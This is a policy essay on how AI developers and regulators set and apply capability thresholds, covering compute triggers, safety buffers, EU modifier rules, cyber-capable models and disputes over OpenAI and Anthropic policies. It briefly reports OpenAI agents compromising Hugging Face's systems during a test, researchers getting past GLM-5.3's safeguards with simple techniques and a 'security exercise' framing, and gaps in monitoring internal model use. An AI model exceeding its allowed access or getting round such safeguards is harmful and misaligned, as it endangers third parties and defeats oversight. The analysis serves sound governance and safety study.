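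By July 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer included the fourfold trigger. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly available models. Between reports, it must analyse a newly released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

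The policy's changelog describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no specific reason for dropping the multiple. One likely reason is that the company had never found a settled way to measure effective compute. In 2025 it still called this an "open research question".

OpenAI had already dropped its multiple in April 2025, also without mentioning the change in its log. Version 2 of its framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not address. Examples include incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and a "significant change" in how the company deploys an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

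OpenAI said it needed a different approach to testing because it was releasing models more often, now that advances in reasoning let it improve them with less training. It planned to run automated tests on every model the framework covered, and to use slower methods, such as expert reviews and laboratory studies, to check from time to time that those tests were still reliable.

| Company | First trigger | Latest edition |
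|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Report every three to six months; extra analysis for "significantly more capable" models |
| OpenAI | More than twofold growth, or a major breakthrough | Any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold |
| Google | Sixfold growth, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Mostly staff judgement, with alert levels set below the critical ones |

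The newer wording covers changes that the multiples of effective compute missed. Publishing a model's weights doesn't increase its effective compute, but it lets outsiders upgrade the model. A new tool may also matter a great deal, even without further training.

The drawback is that a company has to know roughly how capable an updated model is before it can decide whether to test it. Cheap automated tests can help, provided they cover the ability that has changed. OpenAI also presumes that if a model was below the High threshold, versions the company fine-tunes or compresses from it will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. That is sensible for one modest change, but after a long series of them, the original finding is much weaker evidence about the latest version.

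### How large should a safety buffer be?

If a test triggers action only when a model is already dangerous, the company has no time to prepare, so testers set the trigger at a lower level of capability. The gap between that level and the level thought dangerous is the safety buffer.

Anthropic's first policy aimed for a buffer, so that tests would trigger a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the warning at one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold by the next. It is then at about two-thirds of the dangerous level, so the second test triggers the warning before the model reaches that level.

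The buffer therefore has to be larger than all the improvement that could happen before the next test is finished. As a cautious rule:

buffer ≥ gain from training × gain from other upgrades × allowance for weak elicitation

After a fourfold gain from training, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for the other two. If new scaffolding were worth a factor of five, as many past upgrades were, the combined gain would be twentyfold. This somewhat overstates the danger, because upgrades often overlap and because Anthropic tried to test its models with the best techniques it knew, so only later inventions would count. Still, 1.5 is a small margin. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer, or tests at every doubling.

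The right buffer size also depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, or threefold in six months, which a sixfold buffer would cover comfortably. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, so growth would use up the buffer in about five months. If the acceleration that Anthropic forecast in November 2026 arrives, a buffer that was once large enough for its testing interval will become too small.

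Anthropic had dropped the sixfold figure long before that. In its 2024 review, it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been "explicitly designed" to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

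Informal forecasts replaced the buffer. Testers estimated how much a model's results would improve before the next comprehensive round of tests, and the company was to keep the model far enough below the threshold to allow for that improvement. If it could not show that it had done so, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Unlike a fixed multiple, a forecast can follow the pace of progress, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether a company has left enough room.

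A footnote in the 2025 policy contained a better idea than either. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If testers think a twofold increase would make a model dangerous, they should test it again before it reaches a fourfold increase.

A very large buffer has a drawback too, since it would make a company pause for models that are nowhere near dangerous. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this. If the alarm went off and a closer look showed that the buffer was larger than sixfold, the company could write new tests, but it had to pause training first and update the policy with its board's approval. This was a reasonable way to correct a bad test, but it also let the company change the alarm just after it had gone off, when the temptation to do so would be greatest.

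### Six small upgrades

Suppose a developer tests a model fully and then releases six upgrades, each worth a 1.3-fold increase in effective compute.

| Upgrade | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

If the baseline is the last fully tested version, a twofold trigger requires a new test at the third upgrade and a fourfold trigger requires one at the sixth. If the baseline is the previous release, neither trigger fires, even after sixty upgrades. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the last comprehensively assessed model as its baseline, so it would have required a new test at the sixth upgrade. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not specify a baseline for its twofold trigger.

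The example assumes that testers can measure each gain. On the maths test where 200 times as much training compute added 20 points, a 1.3-fold gain would add about one point, which testers could easily mistake for chance. All six gains together would add about six points, so a fixed baseline also makes the change easier to detect.

Anthropic also defined effective compute in 2025 by a model's performance immediately after its original training. If the six upgrades consisted of new tools and scaffolding, that measure might not have registered them, and only the six-month rule would have required a new test. With one upgrade a month, a full assessment would be due at about the sixth upgrade anyway, but with one a week, a developer could release about 26 before the rule required a test. Together, 26 upgrades of this size multiply to a factor of more than 900. Real upgrades would overlap and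 achieve far less, but the six-month rule would not require an earlier test even if they didn't.

Anthropic's current wording is more exposed to this problem than the wording it replaced. A new model triggers the requirement only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card, the document a company publishes with a model, counts. If each of the six upgrades came with such a card, each would be only 1.3 times better than the last model analysed. The cards would involve some testing, but Anthropic aims to be more thorough in its periodic reports. Those reports would catch the accumulated change, because the company must publish them however small the steps have been.

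### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company's policy covers its own models, but another firm may fine-tune one of them without having any policy. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute.

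For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is at 10²⁵. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so under the Commission's substitute rule, a modifier that can neither know nor estimate the figure uses one third of the legal threshold instead. For a model in the AI Act's highest-risk class, that is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original used 10²⁶, this line is ten times lower than the one the true figure would give.

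Now suppose a firm modifies the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations three times, using 33% of the original compute each time. Whether it crosses the line depends on how it counts:

| Way of counting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modification alone, against the original | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All modifications so far, against the original | 33% | 66% | 99% |
| Each modification, against the model it started from | 33% | 25% | 20% |

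The guidelines compare the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model, and they contain no express instruction to add up successive modifications. On a literal reading, none of the three modifications crosses the threshold, although together they use almost as much compute as the original training. If the firm had to add them up, it would become a provider with the second modification.

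The third way of counting is the most permissive, because every modification increases the baseline for the next. A firm could add almost 137% of the original compute in three modifications if each used just under one third of the total so far.

The firm would still be taking a legal risk. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. The Commission could reasonably treat three parts of one project as one modification. This would be harder to argue if three unconnected firms each built on the previous firm's work, since none of them would have made a large change and the third might not know what the first had done.

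Splitting up a project is probably the lesser problem, though, because a very effective upgrade may need less than 1% of the original compute. For GPT-4, one third of the training compute would cost nearly $17 million, more than 30 times as much as such an upgrade. The rule identifies firms that do something close to training a new model. It was never likely to cover most of the upgrades that matter for a capability threshold, and it excludes better scaffolding, which may use no training compute.

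### When the original developer updates its own model

The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on its own model as part of that model's life rather than as creating a new one. The United States similarly argued that its new radars at Thule and Fylingdales were modernised versions of permitted ones. But treating an upgraded model as the same model does not free the provider from its duties, which continue for as long as the model is on the market.

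Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and revise it when circumstances change. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further post-training, a riskier integration into its products or a serious incident.

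Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first exception has a good baseline because the comparison is with the last update, so small changes add up until the company revises the report. The second makes sense if the new model arrives on time and gets its own assessment, but a delayed release could leave the old report standing for longer than intended. The third depends largely on the model chosen for comparison. If that model has been through a full assessment, differences cannot build up unnoticed, but they could if each version only had to resemble the one before.

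OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These could be a first stage, like Anthropic's preliminary assessment in 2025. But the commitment is weak, since OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time".

California's SB 53 instead requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

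This lets the test change as the technology does, but it also lets each company choose how large a change counts and what baseline to measure it from. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers California, does not define "substantially modified", and its most detailed rules on updating reports are for the EU. With wording this open, a company could treat six upgrades of 1.3 as six insubstantial modifications or as one substantial one.

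### Who should answer for someone else's upgrade?

A legislature could put duties on everyone who modifies an advanced model. The duties would then fall on the people who make the change and know what they have done. But a popular model may have thousands of modifiers, and many are small teams adapting it to translate documents or answer customers' questions. These teams could not afford tests for dangerous abilities, and few of their changes would need them.

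Lowering the EU's fraction from one third to 1% would cover more of the important upgrades, but it would also cover many harmless ones and still miss scaffolding. A rule based on capability would match the danger better, but everyone who modified a model would have to run some tests to find out whether the rule applied.

The main alternative is to make the original developer responsible for what others could do with its model. Companies already accept part of this. Anthropic's first policy required that, for its more dangerous models, expert testers also attack any fine-tuning service the company offered. By 2025 Anthropic was including a safety margin in its assessments in case customers modified a model through such a service or a thief modified a stolen copy. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers can also screen the training data and test the result.

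Open-weight developers object that they cannot do the same after publishing a model, and that holding them responsible for every later modification could end open releases, including many that would have done no harm. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that passing the required tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a dangerous model if its weights were public. Supporters of such a rule would reply that this is the right result for a model that strangers could easily make dangerous.

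Legislators might also rely on liability or voluntary guidance. Both cost little for developers who make harmless changes to a model, and liability gives careless developers a reason to take precautions. But neither requires anyone to test a model before releasing it, and a small firm could not pay the damages from a catastrophe.

The original developer is usually best placed to act first, since it knows the model, has the money for tests and decides whether anyone else may change it. Direct duties make more sense for the few modifiers with enough skill and compute to take a model well beyond what its developer tested. The EU's one-third rule singles out large modifiers by how much compute they use, so it can overlook a skilled team that needs very little.

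## Does it matter that an AI upgrade is meant for defence?

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai upgraded its model GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), said that the new version used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". It also described the model's cyber capabilities as "emergent", which suggests that they were a by-product of the model getting better at programming. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported instead that Chinese developers were fine-tuning their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks.

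Whatever Z.ai intended, the upgrade could help a programmer repair a software flaw or help a criminal exploit it. This makes cyber defence the closest AI parallel to an air-defence upgrade.

### How much do repair and attack have in common?

A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability.

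| Step | Needed for repair? | Needed for attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a suspected flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Prove that it is real | Usually | Yes |
| Write a fix and get people to install it | Yes | No |
| Turn the flaw into a working exploit | Sometimes, to judge how serious it is | Yes |
| Move through an organisation's network | Only in authorised tests | Often |

Defenders and attackers have to do the same work to find and prove a software flaw, though for different reasons. To find one, a person or model has to understand what the programmer wanted, notice where the code does something else, and work out how an outsider could reach that part of the program. Proving the flaw means making the program fail in a controlled setting. Maintainers, the people who look after the software, want proof because they receive many false reports.

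After that the tasks differ more. A repairer has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, while an attacker has to turn a failure into control of the program, which can be much harder because modern programs have several layers of protection. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. In one attempt it found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but other protections kept it from the file it was trying to read. It had to add several more stages to the attack, and against the newest versions it also needed a separate, unpublished flaw.

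Acting across a company's network takes further skills, such as finding other machines and avoiding detection. These skills have little to do with repairing code, but they have a defensive use, because companies hire "red teams" to attack their networks and report the weak points.

A model may also be better at one step than another. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of developing exploits.

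### Who could use the restricted models?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity was "a direct result" of its broader skill at coding and at working as an agent.

Anthropic offered the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the company was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its requirements.

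According to *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the model's system card, automated classifiers monitored partners for misuse but did not block their requests. A filter that blocked all work on exploits would have blocked some defensive work too. But without blocking, it was more important for Anthropic to choose trustworthy partners.

OpenAI chose broader access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed verification. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for defensive work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model has a "lower refusal boundary" for legitimate security tasks, meaning that it refuses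 fewer such requests.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program probably had a better chance of getting access under OpenAI's terms than under Anthropic's, as did a dishonest applicant with convincing documents.

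### What did the defenders find?

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan.

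Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the model rated 6,202 of the issues it found as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that more than 90% were real.

That is good evidence that the model found real flaws, but not that other models would have missed them. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos was better at this than its rivals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust its results without the details. Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but it left outsiders unable to check much of the case for the programme.

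### Can defenders patch first?

A fix protects everyone who installs it from every attacker who might have used the flaw. If defenders get a better model a few months before attackers do, they can search the same code first and remove many of its flaws. The programmer Simon Willison supported Anthropic's restriction for roughly this reason, and expected similar abilities to spread before long (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

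By November, software makers had made some progress in fixing vulnerabilities. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) cites Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

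But many maintainers could not keep up. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and only 97 of the findings, about 6%, had confirmed fixes. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious bugs, or 14%, according to longform.social. Some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

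If the 97 fixes came in the 45 days after Anthropic's announcement and maintainers continued at that rate, they would have fixed about 310 of the 1,596, or roughly a fifth, by the end of August. The estimate is crude, and the pace may well have quickened, since some of the reports must have been new in May. But Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by the end of August.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had less than five months before a model with a similar result was free to download.

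Z.ai had added safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so they have an interest in the comparison. Even strong safeguards would have given limited protection once the weights were public.

Epoch AI measured the delay more generally. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, counting back from August, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so their index seems to rate GLM-5.3 somewhat lower than the exploit results do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a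 gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show whether the gap has changed since.

Fixes can also help attackers. When Mozilla adds a repair to Firefox's public code, anyone can study it to find the flaw before users receive the update. In the Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only information available at each version's release. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. If users wait a week for a repair that is already public, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days left to use it.

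The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, and a similar sum on Chrome without success, so the experiment doesn't show that every program is equally exposed. But Mozilla had been one of the most successful users of Mythos Preview, and Firefox was still vulnerable because of the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it. The researchers advised developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deploy them.

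On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or with access to other models from illegal resellers. The agency found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

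That finding gives some support to both sides, because AI had not made established defences useless, but many organisations had not put them in place. Finding thousands more flaws in widely used software does little for a company that has left an old password key where anyone can find it. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. His *One does not simply defend agentically*, published by the NCSC, quotes a maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker can try an exploit as soon as it works, but a defender with a fix may have to persuade someone to shut down a hospital's computers to install it.

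Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, although investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Early access gives a well-staffed company such as Mozilla an advantage, but it is much less useful to volunteers with more reports than they can handle, or to organisations that take months to install a fix.

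### Should a rule look at purpose, ability or access?

The ABM Treaty defined an interceptor partly by its purpose, but an AI model's purpose is a poor guide to what it might do. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber for defenders, and it refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary version. A rule that exempted defensive models would exempt it. The NCSC found attackers using software designed for red teams. Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that their attacks were a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

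Purpose is still useful for judging conduct. It distinguishes the legitimate work of a red team that has the network owner's permission from the same steps taken by a criminal. But permission for one job doesn't show what the next user will do with the model.

A rule based on ability would treat Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 alike, whatever their developers intended. It would also require testers to retest a model after an upgrade. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. About two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had brought the same base model close to Mythos Preview on one measure of the ability to build exploits.

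Deciding which ability should count is harder. A threshold for finding flaws would cover almost any model that programs well, and the restrictions would fall heavily on people who repair software. A threshold for acting across a network would interfere less with repair, but a model below it could still greatly help an attacker who knew how to do the rest. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminals are not held back by any one task and could benefit from help with many.

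Limiting access lets a developer give defenders a strong model without giving it to everyone. This works only if the developer keeps control of the weights and nobody else publishes a comparable model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had already ended any hope of confining these abilities to well-meaning users. That was a little early, since CAISI still found a significant gap at the time, but the argument became much stronger once GLM-5.3 was public. Illegal resellers also weaken access limits, because a developer may verify the person who opened an account without knowing who is using it.

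An access rule also determines who gets help with defence. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to a few companies with closed models. The argument suited Z.ai's business, but the maintainers who struggled with Anthropic's reports were the kind of people Z.ai described.

A sensible rule would decide whether a model needs precautions based on what it can do, and would treat limits on who can use it as one of those precautions. Purpose would matter mainly when a developer decides whether to give someone access or investigates what they have done.

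### What does an access limit do to a capability threshold?

Restricting a model to 50 organisations does not make it less capable, so a model that had already crossed a capability threshold is still over it. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating concerns what a model can do, not how many people may use it. An access limit reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, and it lets the developer monitor users and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It also gives defenders time, though in this case only a few months.

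Access to an AI model can grow in small steps, just as its abilities can. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. If a developer admits 20% more users every month, no single expansion looks large, but after a year there are almost nine times as many users. Someone reviewing the risk should compare the current number of users with the number at the last full review, not with last month's number.

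The case for restricting a model also weakens when others publish something similar, even though the model has not changed. The developer may then reasonably give more people access, but it should not record the model as below the threshold. If it did, it would have no reason to protect the weights or to test the next upgrade from the right baseline. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so outsiders cannot tell from its thresholds when the company would have to restrict another model like Mythos Preview, or when it could lift the restrictions.

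## How have disputes over AI thresholds been handled?

In four disputes during 2025 and 2026, the company that wrote the threshold also decided how it applied to its own model. Critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of reading their rules too loosely, but no outsider made a binding decision.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It still applied the stronger safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it had not used for any earlier model.

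According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required ASL-3 for a model that reached the threshold and for one that staff had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the requirement. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4.

Anthropic still presented the decision as voluntary caution. It noted that the policy let it use a higher standard even when it was not sure a model needed one, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. On a plain reading of the rule, the company had little choice but to apply the protections until it finished those tests.

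Some critics were more concerned about a promise in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, to define the warning tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed the level below, ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had changed this commitment before releasing Opus 4. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it had treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without ever finding that it was one. Anthropic did say it had ruled out the need for safeguards beyond ASL-3, which ASL-4 tests would have been designed to check.

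A weakness of precautionary classification is that a company can apply safeguards early, which is good for everyone else, but still avoid other duties that depend on a formal finding.

Acting early also gave Anthropic time to improve the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun this work in anticipation of future models. Besides screening conversations, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. If the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy one terabyte of weights, which would give staff time to notice.

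### GPT-4.1: was it a frontier model?

OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 a month earlier, on 14 April 2025, without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one.

OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework the next day. It covered "every frontier model" the company planned to release, but gave only two examples, o1 and o3, instead of a definition. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, would make the final decision on whether the framework covered a model. The company also promised to publish test results for "major deployments", but did not define that term either.

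TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. The company replied that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, which came out two days after GPT-4.1.

The disagreement depended on which model GPT-4.1 was compared with. It was a large improvement on the older GPT-4o, and in a comparison by OpenAI, paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. But it did not advance the frontier when measured against o3.

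OpenAI's baseline makes some sense, because a model weaker than one already available may add little danger. But it would also let a company release any number of models slightly weaker than its best one without reporting on them. Without published tests, outsiders had to trust that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the areas that mattered. OpenAI could have answered the criticism with a short report giving a few scores.

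OpenAI did not change its decision, and it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. It also launched a website called the Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often. The same argument would be harder to make under California's SB 53, which now defines a frontier model by training compute.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a clause with two readings

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law.

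OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's launch as the first that the company treated as High capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule this out, because the model had passed the warning levels on all three of the company's tests.

The new model's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was uneven. It did no better on exercises from hacking competitions, but its score on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications rose from 87% to 90%, and it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8. The gain on the web test amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI used that test to measure consistency, where it had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to fall short of the High threshold, so a very small improvement may have helped the new model reach it.

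The framework required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in this area. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research. The list of requirements contained no further condition, but the adjacent column describing the risk referred to such models "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

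In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

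The critics' reading fits the wording better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, long before the dispute, noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment and mentioned no second condition. OpenAI's explanation of the purpose is still plausible, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to sabotage its developer.

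OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each ability. It acted on the hacking threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, but set aside the autonomy condition because it had no evidence that the model met it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

The evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers at CAISI found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on longer attacks.

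OpenAI had contributed to this difficulty in April 2025 with the second version of its framework. The first version had tracked autonomy as a category with its own thresholds. In the second, the company moved long-range autonomy to a list of research subjects because it thought the risks were not yet well enough understood. Ten months later, a safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, which no longer had a threshold.

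The choice of reading mattered in practice because OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after it had taken place. The company conceded that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Three months later, OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The new document describes the same level of hacking ability in similar words, but it does not specifically require safeguards against misalignment at that level.

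OpenAI had a good reason to write a separate document, because the Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the disputed clause is now in a document that OpenAI does not present as its legal framework, so a similar complaint would be harder to bring.

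### Astra and the promise to halt

The disputed clause was meant to protect against what a model might do while its developer was still using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring all training runs and other uses in which its models had tools.

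Some critics thought OpenAI had already crossed the higher Critical threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin said the model "looks awfully like" it had met the Critical definition. In August, OpenAI maintained that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The rating mattered because the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

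OpenAI then reached the Critical level by its own judgement with Astra, a newer model that had not been involved in the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some advanced training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning |
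| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Whether the company did enough depends on what "halt" meant, because it never stopped all work on Astra. In its defence, OpenAI had not yet made a formal finding on 7 August, and the clause let work resume once it had specified the safeguards.

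That defence would be stronger if the framework had included the safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still using the same version when Astra became Critical. It therefore set the standard for a Critical model in a series of announcements, while also deciding whether its own model met that standard.

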